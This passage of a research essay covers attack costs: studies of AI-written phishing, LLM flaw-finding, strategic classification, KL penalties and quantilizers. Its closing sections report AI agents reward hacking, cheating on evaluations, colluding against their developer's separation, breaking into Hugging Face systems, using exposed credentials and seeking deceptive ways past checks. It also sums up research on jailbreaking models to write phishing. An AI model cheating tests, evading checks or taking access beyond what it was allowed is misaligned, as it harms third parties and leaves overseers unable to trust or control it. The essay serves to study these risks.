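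The 10 cents is an assumption, and a scammer may still need a person to take over to collect the money. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, argued that language models can build a victim's trust over days or weeks, but their experiment used only emails with links.

### Testing tailored emails on volunteers

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) measured how well AI-written phishing works on people. The researchers recruited 101 volunteers, mainly through universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly assigned them to four groups. The share who clicked a link was 12% for ordinary spam, 54% for emails written by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails, and 56% for AI emails that a person had checked.

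With about 25 people in each group, the experiment was large enough to show that the AI emails did better than ordinary spam, but too small to show that they were as good as the experts' emails. The experts also sent the same email to everyone in their group, while the AI system wrote a different one for each person.

The researchers needed about 34 minutes to research a person and write an email by hand, which would cost $3.10 at the average Russian wage they used. The AI system did the same work for about four cents. The researchers added one cent for web domains, because filters start blocking a domain that sends too many messages.

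Heiding and colleagues then estimated the profit. They assumed that a successful fraud brings in $136 and that 2.35% of clicks lead to one, the typical share of visitors who buy from a legitimate online business. Each AI email would then bring in $1.72 on average, enough to cover its own cost but not the cost of an email written by hand. Recovering the estimated $16,120 cost of building the system would take about 10,200 emails, or about 54,100 if only 0.6% of clicks led to a fraud.

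Nobody in the experiment lost money, so the share of clicks that lead to payment is a guess. Even if that guess is far too high, the result for an individual email holds. If each email costs five cents, an attacker breaks even when one click in about 1,500 earns him $136. If each email costs half an hour of Russian wages, he needs one in 27. These figures leave out the work of turning a click into money, which Heiding and colleagues acknowledged would reduce the profits.

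### Older volunteers and cheaper messages

Heiding and Lermen tested AI-written emails on 108 older people from two organizations in California. They sent 268 emails, and 12 people clicked a link in at least one. That is 11% of the people and about 4.5% of the emails. The volunteers knew the study was about emails, which may have made them more careful. Language models wrote all the emails, so the study provides no comparison with human-written ones.

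At that click rate, and under the earlier payment assumptions, an email would earn about 14 cents instead of $1.72. That would still cover a cost of five cents, but not if only 0.6% of clicks led to a fraud. One volunteer who clicked, an 85-year-old retired physician, said he had recently nearly lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

Writing may now cost even less. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) estimate that generating an email tailored to someone's public social media posts costs $0.002 to $0.004. The lengths and prices they report for the most expensive model they tested come to about $0.012, so their estimate may be too low for that model. Either amount is tiny compared with the cost of half an hour of work.

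The researchers had 70 paid volunteers rate a selection of messages from 1 (not at all suspicious) to 5 (extremely suspicious). For ethical reasons, they didn't send the emails to the people described in them. AI-written phishing averaged 2.75 and real phishing 4.44, while the genuine emails shown alongside the AI ones averaged 3.11. The real phishing came from a database of reported attacks, which probably contains too many of the clumsy emails that people recognize. The genuine emails were about 20 years old and may have looked odd. The ratings suggest that bad writing no longer gives phishing away, but they don't measure how often the emails would succeed.

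### From clicks to losses

There is much less evidence about what victims have lost. *SoK*, a survey of research on AI-written phishing (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), cites over $10.3 million in reported losses in 2025 from phishing that involved language models. By comparison, Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud of all kinds in 2024, according to FBI figures quoted by Heiding and Lermen.

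The $10.3 million is about 0.2% of that amount, but it probably leaves out most of the relevant cases. Few victims can tell whether a person or a program wrote to them, and many never report the crime. Even a complete count would not show how much the models had added to losses, because some of these victims would have fallen for a human-written message.

Chen and colleagues also cite an industry report that found signs of AI use in 82.6% of phishing emails. That suggests attackers have adopted the tools, but it doesn't show that they earn more with them. The survey also includes industry click rates of up to 54% for AI phishing and 12% for traditional campaigns. These match the result from the 101 volunteers, so they shouldn't count as separate evidence from real attacks.

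Criminals use language models in organized fraud. Heiding and Lermen worked with Reuters journalists who documented scam compounds in Southeast Asia where captives had to use them on victims. Labour there is cheap because the workers can't leave, so the operators may save less on wages than other scammers. The larger benefit to them may be fluent writing in languages their captives don't speak.

### Cheap searches for software flaws

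Language models can also lower the cost of finding weaknesses in software. Carlini and colleagues described the value of such an attack as follows:

value = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding and exploiting the flaw

Programs with a few hundred users have been fairly safe because a skilled person's time costs more than an attacker could earn from them. To see whether this was changing, researchers had a language model examine 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. The model flagged 54 as vulnerable, at a total cost of $270. The researchers confirmed flaws in 19, three of them serious.

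The model cost $90 per serious flaw, not counting the time spent checking its reports. If a person had spent an hour on each of the 54 reports at $50 an hour, checking would have cost $2,700, ten times as much as the model. Carlini and colleagues considered the attack too expensive to be practical in early 2025, but expected models to become cheaper and able to check their own findings.

Researchers estimated the cost of using a language model to search stolen files for valuable information. In half a million emails from the energy company Enron, the model found over 600 passwords, about twice as many as ordinary search software. The search cost at least $60, compared with $1.50 using the software. They calculated that the extra expense was worthwhile if a password was worth more than 40 cents. Finding material for blackmail required a better model and would have cost several thousand dollars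 for the whole collection.

By mid-2026, AI agents (language models that can use software tools) could carry out some attacks from start to finish in simulations. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang et al., 2026) tested them on smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency automatically, by recreating past thefts on copies of the original blockchains. Across 200 cases, the most successful agent took a simulated $57.4 million at a cost of $2.39 per case.

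The average take was $287,000, so an attacker who spent $2.39 examining each contract would break even if one in 120,000 yielded that much. Real attackers would probably do worse, because every contract in the test had a flaw that someone had already exploited, and the agents may have learned about some of the thefts in training. A few large thefts could also account for most of the total.

Defenders can run the same search, but only some of them gain from it. Suppose one contract in 1,000 has a flaw that would let a thief take $10,000. At $2.39 per contract, finding one flaw costs an average of $2,390. A thief makes a profit, but a researcher who receives a 10% reward for reporting the flaw loses $1,390. An owner who checks a single contract spends $2.39 to avoid an expected loss of $10.

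The owner still has to fix the flaw. In tests by Huang and colleagues, the best score was 43.7% for exploiting flaws and 23.4% for repairing them. People can write repairs themselves, but owners of small programs may not bother. When Carlini and colleagues reported the flaws they found in browser extensions, only one developer replied and fixed the problem.

### Cheaper filters and automated decoys

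Defenders can also use language models to screen suspicious mail. In a test by Heiding and colleagues, one model caught 97.25% of 363 phishing emails. If a mail provider blocked that share, an attacker would have to send about 36 emails to deliver one, raising his cost per delivered message from five cents to $1.82. That is more than the $1.72 each one would earn under the researchers' middle assumption.

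The model raised no false alarms, but the researchers tested it on only 18 legitimate emails. A filter that wrongly blocks 15% of legitimate mail, which no provider could use, would still have about a 5% chance of passing that test. Attackers can also revise their emails until the emails get past the filter, since they have access to the same models, as Heiding and Lermen pointed out.

Plice and his co-authors wanted to waste spammers' money with false customers. Automated decoys make this cheaper, since a language model can now play the customer. In *The Imitation Game*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025) used decoys posing as victims to contact 53 people who appeared to be running video-chat scams on Telegram. Of these, 30 carried on a natural conversation, eight broke it off early and 15 never replied.

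The conversations typically lasted only three rounds, and the researchers checked every message before sending it, so the decoys may have taken more of the researchers' time than the scammers'. Yao and colleagues proposed wasting scammers' time on a larger scale but did not measure the effect. The decoys were more useful for learning how the scammers collected money. All 30 scammers who kept talking revealed at least one payment method, which could help defenders find accounts to close, as test purchases did with pharmacy spam.

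Decoys could wipe out the profit of a scammer who answers his own mail. In the earlier example, the absurd email brought 100 replies, and the scammer made $5,500 after spending $20 on each conversation. If 400 decoys also replied, he would spend another $8,000 and lose $2,500. But if a chatbot answered for him at 10 cents per conversation, the decoys would cost him only $40. Automation therefore weakens this defense too, unless the decoys can keep a person busy at the payment stage.

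### The net effect so far

Heiding and colleagues concluded that language models help attackers far more than defenders, but their economic model covers only the attacker's costs and income. None of these experiments measures the net effect, which would require comparing fraud losses and defense spending with what they would have been without the models. Britain's total losses from payment fraud rose by only 6% between 2020 and 2025, so cheaper writing has not caused a large increase there, though stronger bank checks may have offset part of its effect.

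Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues concluded that the attacker's main difficulty is again getting the message delivered. Heiding and colleagues assumed that a $1 domain can send 100 emails before filters block it. At that rate, the domain adds one cent to the cost of each email, more than the 0.4 cents for writing the text. If filters blocked the domain after ten emails, the total cost per email would rise from 1.4 cents to 10.4 cents, and a cheaper language model could save the attacker less than half a cent of that.

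## Mathematical models of gaming that costs something

A provider that knows what a link or account costs a spammer still has to decide how to use that knowledge in its ranking formula or filter. Computer scientists call this strategic classification, the problem of sorting people or their pages correctly when those people can pay to change the features the rule measures.

### Moving the threshold

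*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models the problem as a game between Jury and Contestant. Jury first publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant reads the rule and may then change his features, at a cost that both players know. Jury wants to accept the people who deserved it before they changed anything. In the paper's example, a school notices that children from homes with many books do well. If it admits pupils on that basis, parents can fill the attic with unread books.

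A contestant games the rule only if acceptance is worth more to him than the cost of the cheapest change that would get him accepted. Suppose a school wants to admit everyone with at least 50 points, acceptance is worth $10, and each extra point costs $2. Anyone less than 5 points below the threshold can profit by gaming it, so a threshold of 50 admits people who started above 45. If the school raises the threshold to 55, people who started between 45 and 50 give up, while those who started above 50 still get in. Someone with exactly 50 points would break even. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) has a similar example, in which raising a cutoff from 50 to 52 restores perfect accuracy.

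The repair forces honest applicants to spend money too. Someone who started with 51 points deserves a place but now has to spend $8 to get it. If the applicants between 50 and 55 are spread evenly, they spend an average of $5 each, half of what acceptance is worth to them. Similarly, in web search, the owner of a good page has to buy links because the owners of bad pages do.

If acceptance is worth $1,000, people can profitably gain up to 500 points. On a scale from 0 to 100, everyone can then afford a perfect score, so no threshold separates deserving applicants from undeserving ones. On a scale with no upper limit, a threshold of 550 would still work in theory, but deserving applicants would have to spend up to $1,000 each. No threshold is high enough if the value of acceptance is unlimited.

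The school also has to know how much a point costs. If a point really costs $1, a threshold of 55 admits everyone who started above 45. If it costs $4, the same threshold turns away deserving people who started between 50 and 52.5.

With more than one feature, the best rule can be hard to compute even when the costs are known. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method for "separable" costs, where each situation has its own price and moving from one to another costs the difference. For general costs, they proved that even a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard to find, so no known method can find one quickly in large cases. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) still treats the best rule as infeasible to compute and studies local optima instead.

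Rough cost estimates may be good enough in practice. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They estimated how much revenue a spammer would lose by changing each feature of a review. Removing a link to malware, for example, is expensive because the link is the purpose of the review. Their method beat a standard classifier even when their cost estimates were far off and spammers gamed only a little. The gaming followed the researchers' assumptions, though, so the test doesn't show how real spammers would have responded.

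### When some people game more cheaply than others

Raising the threshold works because everyone can gain the same number of points. Suppose instead that some applicants pay $2 per point and others, who know the tricks, pay 50 cents. The second group can gain up to 20 points, so a threshold of 55 admits members who started with as few as 35. A threshold of 70 keeps out those who started below 50, but it also turns away deserving applicants from the first group who started between 50 and 65. No single threshold is right for both groups, and the school can't tell from a score which group an applicant belongs to.

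Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, worked out what a designer should do about this. In their model, a person's score has two parts:

score = natural score + m × w × gaming ability

Here w is the weight the designer gives the score when making a decision, and m is how easy the score is to manipulate. A higher weight makes gaming more worthwhile, so people do more of it. If everyone had the same gaming ability, all scores would rise by the same amount and the designer could subtract that amount. When abilities differ, the score partly measures how able or willing someone is to game. For a search engine, the natural score is a page's relevance, and gaming ability includes how much the page's owner is willing to spend on search optimization.

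A naive designer estimates the right weight from data collected before anyone had a reason to game. After people respond, she estimates it again, and may repeat this until the new estimate matches the weight she already uses. Frankel and Kartik call that weight a fixed point and show that it is still too high. In their example, the naive designer's weight is 1, the fixed point is 0.7 and the optimum is 0.6.

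The following example reproduces those weights. It assumes that natural scores have a variance of 1, that gaming ability is unrelated to them, and that gaming adds a variance of 0.875 × w².

| Weight on the score | Share of the variation in scores due to gaming | Average squared error of the decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the score) | None | 1.00 |
| 1 (naive) | 47% | 0.87 |
| 0.7 (fixed point) | 30% | 0.30 |
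| 0.6 (about the best) | 24% | 0.27 |

The naive designer does hardly better than someone who ignores the score. Most of the improvement comes from reaching the fixed point, and the last step adds a little more. A weight of 0.7 already fits the data, so lowering it slightly does almost no direct harm, while reducing gaming and making every score more informative.

The designer has to keep the weight at 0.6, even though the best weight for the new, cleaner data is about 0.76, because people will game more if she raises it again. Competition makes this restraint harder. Frankel and Kartik point out that a bank puts itself at a disadvantage to other banks if it gives credit data less weight than their accuracy justifies. A dominant search engine has more freedom to keep the weight low.

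*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that as people gain more from a high score, the score carries more information about their gaming ability and less about their natural behavior. Making the score visible to more observers can have this effect, because it gives people another reason to raise it. A measure of a website's reputation may therefore become less reliable for a search engine once advertisers and AI companies start using it too.

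Gaming can also improve a ranking if those who game most deserve to rank highest. Berman and Katona (2013), in *The Role of Search Engine Optimization in Search Marketing*, modelled two websites competing for the top place in a search engine that measures quality with some error. Each site spends more on optimization if a visitor is worth more to it. When the better site also earns more per visitor, moderate optimization corrects some of the search engine's mistakes. When the worse site earns more, as with spammers who mislead visitors, optimization makes the ranking worse.

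Most companies respond to gaming by retraining the rule, but this doesn't always produce a stable rule. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) simulated a rule based on three behaviors, the most informative of which was also the easiest to change. The ordinary rule had an average squared error of about 4,200 once people responded to it. Retraining on the new data reduced this to about 1,500, but the next retraining brought it back to 4,200, and the rule was still switching between good and bad versions after 1,000 rounds. A rule that anticipated the gaming had an average squared error of 7.

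The researchers chose these numbers to show how badly retraining can go. Retraining worked in a similar simulation in an earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), because each round used the data from all previous rounds, which showed how people had responded to earlier rules. The error fell from about 4,000 to 626 and then to 8. When the designer in the same simulation thought gaming cost twice as much as it did and overlooked how changing one behavior affects the cost of changing another, the error rose from 1.9 to 10.8, still far below that of the ordinary rule.

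### A field test in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues then tested the idea on people. Lenders in Kenya use data from applicants' phones to decide how much to lend them, and some applicants have learned to take advantage of this. The researchers quote a Bloomberg story about a man who used 30 SIM cards to study one lender's decisions for several months, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. Each week, the app offered them a challenge. In the first stage of the experiment there were two kinds:

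- In control weeks, participants received a fixed payment and had no reason to change anything.
- In other weeks, the app paid them for one behavior, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every call they received.

The researchers compared the two to estimate what each behavior cost to change. They assumed that each additional action is harder than the last, so that d extra actions cost ½ × c × d². A person who earns r cents per action then stops at d = r / c. For sending texts, c was about 0.035, so a reward of one cent per text would bring about 29 extra texts a week. For making calls, c was 0.48, so the same reward per call would bring about two extra calls. Receiving more calls was harder still, since it depends on other people, and the average length of evening calls hardly changed. People in the top tenth of gaming ability found it at least twice as easy to change their behavior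 as those in the bottom tenth.

In the last stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed from their phone use that they had a high income, were intelligent, or had some other characteristic. The researchers randomly assigned each participant either an ordinary rule or one that allowed for the estimated costs of gaming. The ordinary rule for income paid for outgoing calls and incoming texts and deducted money for outgoing texts. The adjusted rule ignored incoming texts, which are easy to obtain, cut the deduction for outgoing texts by almost three-quarters, and left the payment for calls nearly unchanged.

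Some participants saw only the goal, while others saw the exact formula and a calculator for trying it out. The table shows the typical error, which is the difference in dollars between what the rule paid people and what it should have paid given their real characteristics.

| | Ordinary rule | Adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if nobody games | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Participants saw only the goal | $3.78 | $3.71 |
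| Participants saw the formula | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Adjusting the rule to allow for gaming made it slightly less accurate when people didn't know the formula, but clearly more accurate when they did. Compared with keeping the ordinary rule secret, publishing it raised the error by 23%, while publishing the adjusted rule raised it by only 9.3%. The adjusted rule also did better for income alone, but each published rule had fewer than 100 weekly results, too few to rule out chance.

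The adjusted rule succeeded, but the model behind it greatly overestimated the damage from gaming. It predicted that publishing the ordinary rule would raise the error to $7.78, but the actual error was $4.64. Even without gaming, phone use explained only about 3% of the differences in income.

Secrecy worked well in this experiment. Participants who saw only the goal changed their behavior in the wrong direction more often than in the right one. But they had a week to guess the rule and could gain at most about $10, whereas the man with 30 SIM cards had months and could gain $30,000. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) models people in his position, who don't know the rule but can estimate it from examples of its decisions.

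Experiments like this are expensive, so it would help if people could say what is hard to change. In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) compared the measured costs with answers to hypothetical questions. The answers implied that making calls was about 1.4 times as costly to change as sending texts, but the experiment put the ratio at about 14. Even so, their model predicted that an income rule based on the survey would achieve about four-fifths of the improvement possible with the measured costs. For intelligence, the survey-based rule achieved no improvement.

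### Charging a model for unusual behavior

The designers of an AI system can impose a cost themselves. Companies commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They first train a reward model, a program that predicts how people would rate an answer, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The reward model is a proxy and makes mistakes, so the language model may learn to produce answers that score well without being good. To limit this, designers subtract a penalty for departing from a reference model, usually the language model as it was before this training:

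objective = average reward − λ × KL divergence

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and λ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. It is calculated by dividing each possible answer's new probability by its old one, taking the logarithm, and averaging the results using the new probabilities. If the reference model gives a certain answer 1% of the time and the trained model gives it half the time, the divergence is about 1.6. If the reference model gives that answer only once in a million times, and the trained model still gives it half the time, the divergence is about 6.2. The penalty is only about four times as high for an answer that was 10,000 times as rare.

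A spammer or a Kenyan phone user spends money and effort, which the defender has to estimate. The designer of an AI system knows the KL penalty exactly because she sets it, but it measures only statistical distance from the reference model. A useful answer that the reference model would rarely have given can be penalized as much as an equally rare harmful one, and a bad habit that the reference model already had is not penalized at all. The threshold example needed a known cost and a limited benefit. A KL penalty provides the known cost, but the benefit depends on how large the reward model's mistakes can be.

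*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as the sum of an answer's true value and an error, and shows that the outcome depends on the error's tail, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds some size t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t, and light-tailed if that chance shrinks at least about as fast as an exponential.

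With heavy-tailed rewards, a model can obtain an arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily little divergence from the reference model. It behaves like the reference model almost all the time and very occasionally gives an answer with an enormous score. In the next table's example, the reference model's chance of a score above t is 1/t² in the heavy-tailed case and e^(−t) in the light-tailed case. In each row, the average reward rises by at least 10.

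| Score of the extreme answers | How often the trained model gives one | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| Over 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| Over 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

In the heavy-tailed case, the model's penalty shrinks as it pursues more extreme answers. If those answers score highly because of errors, users gain nothing, because the other answers are only as good as they were before training. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. In the light-tailed case, this strategy doesn't reduce the penalty, because extreme answers are so rare in the reference model that making them even slightly common incurs a large penalty. If the errors are also independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, the true value of the best model for the objective keeps rising as the designer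 lowers λ.

The theorem shows that such a model exists, but not that training will find it. Kwa and colleagues thought that with a fixed λ, training would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence, which might still produce good answers. They were more worried about a common variant that holds the divergence near a target. Once the reward is large, a model that can't diverge further from the reference can increase its reward more by making its rare errors more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers. Capping the reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, much as a limit on the value of acceptance makes the threshold repair possible.

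The researchers examined two open reward models to see which case applies in practice. They scored 30,000 random strings with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts that a chatbot had written. Most of the results looked light-tailed, although the larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. They also searched for text that the larger model would score unusually high. The best they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. A chatbot that used it 1% of the time would raise its average reward by about 0.02, at a divergence of 13.35.

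That is reassuring about those two small reward models, but the researchers measured rewards and could only infer the errors. The favorable theorem also requires errors to be independent of true value, and they thought this was probably not the case in practice. They concluded that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked as well as it has, and warned that future sources of reward might have heavier tails.

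Another objection is that the divergence usually compares the probabilities of individual actions, but a small change in one action can lead to a very different situation. Kwa and colleagues cite Laidlaw and others (2024), who found that such a penalty can be ineffective and proposed comparing how often the system ends up in each situation instead. This would catch a rare action with large consequences more reliably, but it doesn't solve the problem of heavy tails, which affects KL divergence whichever probabilities it compares.

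### Limiting every action separately

A quantilizer limits how much more likely any single action can become. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it in a paper announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). Her abstract imagines an AI system told to make money on the stock market, which pursues the best possible result without regard to whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer doesn't look for the best action. It works as follows:

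1. The designer chooses a trusted distribution of actions, such as the things a competent human trader might do.
2. The system ranks these actions by their expected score.
3. It picks one at random from the top share q, in proportion to how likely each was in the trusted distribution.

With q = 0.01, the system picks from the top 1% of actions. This makes each of those actions 100 times as likely as before and rules out the rest. If harm can't be negative, the expected harm is therefore at most 1/q, or 100, times that of the trusted distribution, however wrong the score is.

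Suppose human traders choose among 10,000 equally likely actions, one of which would cause $10,000 of damage to other people, while the rest are harmless. The expected harm from their choice is $1. If the harmful action has the highest score, a system that always picks the highest-scoring action causes $10,000 of damage. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 100 actions has a 1% chance of choosing the harmful one, so its expected harm is $100.

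A KL penalty gives no such guarantee for individual actions. In the second row of the heavy-tailed example, the model gave one-in-a-million answers 1% of the time, making them 10,000 times as likely, but its divergence from the trusted distribution was only 0.08. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could make those answers at most 100 times as likely, even though it diverges more overall, at 4.6.

The guarantee limits a quantilizer's harm but does not ensure any benefit. Kwa and colleagues also studied a system that, much like a quantilizer, picks at random among answers scoring above a threshold. If the scoring errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value back to that of the reference model. A quantilizer with a very small q could then allow much more harm than the trusted distribution without achieving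 a higher average true value.

Whether 100 times the original harm is acceptable depends on what the harm is and how often the system acts. If a human trader has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster with each decision, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may have a one-in-10,000 chance. Over 10,000 independent decisions, the chance of at least one disaster is about 1% for the trader and as much as 63% for the quantilizer. Choosing q = 0.5 would keep the quantilizer's chance below 2%, but the system would do little more than avoid the worse half of what people already do.

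## Whether a misaligned AI has a profit motive, a budget and alternatives

In reward hacking, an AI system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend, much as a spammer games a ranking formula, but the system earns no money by doing so. Cost-based defense assumes that attackers seek profit, have limited budgets and have alternatives, and that the remaining losses are tolerable. All four assumptions may fail for a misaligned AI system.

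It also matters whether the system is still in training. During training, a developer's software scores the system's attempts at tasks and adjusts the system to make high-scoring behavior more likely. A deployed agent works on tasks after training has ended, and it may pursue goals it acquired in training even when nobody is scoring it. Agents that a developer is only testing count as deployed here, because testing doesn't change them.

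| Premise | Spammer | System in training | Deployed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks profit | Stops when a campaign loses money | Repeats whatever scored well | May weigh costs against its goal |
| Has a limited budget | His own money and time | The developer's computing time | The computing time its operator allows, plus anything it can obtain |
| Has alternatives | Other frauds or honest work | Honest solutions or other tricks | Honest solutions, other tricks or admitting failure |
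| Losses are tolerable | Usually a few seconds of a reader's time | Usually, as the developer can discard the system | Anything from a faked test result to irreversible harm |

### What training reinforces

A spammer who loses money on every message can stop sending them, but an AI system in training can't quit, because the developer's software keeps giving it tasks. It stops using an exploit only if another approach scores better or the developer penalizes the exploit.

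Suppose honest work on a set of programming tasks passes the tests 30% of the time. A trick always passes, but the system at first tries it in one attempt in 1,000. In a simple model of training, each round makes an approach more common in proportion to its average score. The ratio of tricks to honest attempts grows by a factor of 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3, every round, so the trick accounts for more than half of all attempts after six rounds. If honest work passes 90% of the time, this takes 66 rounds.

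In training, the equivalent of a spammer's costs is how hard a trick is to find compared with honest work. If a trick turns up once in a billion attempts and training consists of a million attempts, it has only a 0.1% chance of ever appearing, and training can't reinforce something that never happens. A developer can also make tricks less attractive by giving the system easier tasks or better skills, much as good jobs might draw people away from spamming.

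Checks can raise the cost further. Let s be the chance that honest work succeeds and d the share of tricks the developer catches. If a trick that goes unnoticed scores 1 and a caught one scores 0, the trick's average score is 1 − d. Honest work does better when:

d > 1 − s

If caught tricks score −1 instead, the developer has to catch only half as many.

| Chance that honest work succeeds | Share to catch if caught tricks score 0 | Share to catch if caught tricks score −1 |
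|---|---|---|
| 90% | Over 10% | Over 5% |
| 30% | Over 70% | Over 35% |
| 0% (an impossible task) | Even 100% only makes the two equal | Over 50% |

Impossible tasks are dangerous in training because honest work always scores zero, so any trick that sometimes goes unnoticed scores higher on average. Developers sometimes set such tasks by accident. OpenAI described one in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). An agent had to set the time of a post on a practice social media site, but the site offered no way to do this. The agent searched its surroundings, gained control of the machine and changed the time anyway. The reward it received made similar behavior more likely.

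OpenAI reviewed the training of one of its research models and found that cheating had become more common as training went on. Most of it was looking up answers on public websites or in old versions of the software. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed. Each patch makes cheating harder, as a new email filter rule makes spamming harder, but it removes only the tricks that somebody has noticed.

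### Habits, costs and limited goals

The researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that rewards shape a system's behavior without necessarily making reward its goal. A deployed agent may therefore keep using a trick that no longer earns reward.

METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, found a possible example in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using a strategy the task did not allow. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic software.

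METR was estimating how long a task, measured in human working time, the model could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours, about 24 times as long, when it counted as success. METR considered neither number reliable, but the gap suggests how much a model could gain by cheating in training if nobody caught it. METR's usual method counts detected cheating as failure, so the model gained nothing from it. A spammer would probably give up a method that stopped making money, but METR was not training the model, so marking its cheating as failure could not change its behavior.

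Some agents do weigh costs. In July 2026, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Most were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol.

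One agent gave up a plan for testing the scoring program because the risk to its own task was too high. It wrote that the plan had under a 5% chance of helping and over a 10% chance of doing damage. A spammer considering an expensive campaign might reason the same way. But another agent agreed to sacrifice its own run for an experiment that could help the others. It thought its own chances were already close to zero, so the threat of failure didn't deter it.

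Some agents also tried harder when cheating appeared more difficult. They had worked out the answers to their tasks but believed that a program would read their records and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have just submitted their answers. Instead, many spent days looking for deceptive ways to get past the check they imagined. A spammer who puts in more effort has less time for other work, but these agents had no other use for the computing time OpenAI had given them, so they gave up almost nothing by continuing.

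An agent with a limited goal, such as passing one test, might stop once it succeeds, because it would gain nothing from taking further risks. An agent that wants as much of something as possible always has a reason to continue. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* (2014) that even a limited goal might not lead to limited behavior. An AI system told to make exactly one million paperclips can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly, so it might use ever more resources to check.

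That worry assumes the system cares about tiny reductions in uncertainty and gives up little to get them. The agents in the Hugging Face incident seem to have had narrower aims. One leading agent hoped Hugging Face's systems would be connected to its own task, and appeared to lose interest when others found no such connection. Its record ends soon afterwards, so METR could not rule out that it had run out of time.

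### Who pays for the attempts

The operator of an AI agent can limit how much the agent spends, because the operator pays for the computing time and can end the run, whereas an email provider has no such control over a spammer. In the Hugging Face incident, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. METR thought an outside process had probably ended their runs. Activity then fell sharply, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day. The stoppage was apparently an accident, but the ability to end an attacker's runs would have been very useful against Storm.

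A smaller budget can also prevent cheating from starting. OpenAI found that agents could become more likely to join the message board when it let them reason for longer. But honest work on difficult tasks also needs time. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this trade-off on programming tasks. Letting models submit several answers, with feedback after each failure, raised the average share of ordinary tasks they solved from 80% to 83%, but also raised the rate of cheating on impossible tasks from 33% to 38%.

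Limiting each agent's budget doesn't limit what many agents can do together. Suppose each agent has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a trick that works on every task. If 1,200 agents search independently and share what they find, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1,200, or about 70%. Agents in the Hugging Face incident pooled their budgets in this way. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to another agent on the same task that had much more computing time left. Other agents recruited help for risky experiments from agents whose time was running out.

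In training, the developer's budget also pays for the search for exploits. A trick that appears in one attempt in a million has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in three million attempts. Spending more on training makes the system more capable but also gives rare tricks more chances to appear.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an advanced AI system with almost any goal would seek more resources than it was given, because they would help it achieve the goal. He argued that even a chess-playing robot might try to break into other machines for more computing power, unless its designers took precautions. Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), arguing that systems with very different final goals would share some intermediate goals, including acquiring resources.

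The argument can apply to a system without long-term plans. Carlsmith pointed out in *Scheming AIs* (2023) that a system interested only in its score on the current task might still try to take control of the scoring if that would raise its score.

An agent that can take over outside machines avoids its operator's limit, much as a botnet's owner avoids the cost of proof of work. During the July incident, agents used a machine that another company's customer had rented, and passwords and access keys that people had left exposed online.

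The resource argument shows that resources are useful, but not that they are always worth the effort of getting them. An agent with ten minutes left has little use for a machine that takes an hour to break into. To find out why agents joined the attack, METR had AI programs classify the reasoning of 100 of them, allowing several reasons for each. The programs classified 66 agents as interested in shared machines or access keys, and 97 as interested in how their tasks would be scored. METR did not check these classifications carefully. The results are consistent with Omohundro's argument that agents seek resources as a means to other goals, but they don't show that these agents wanted power for its own sake.

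### When honest work cannot succeed

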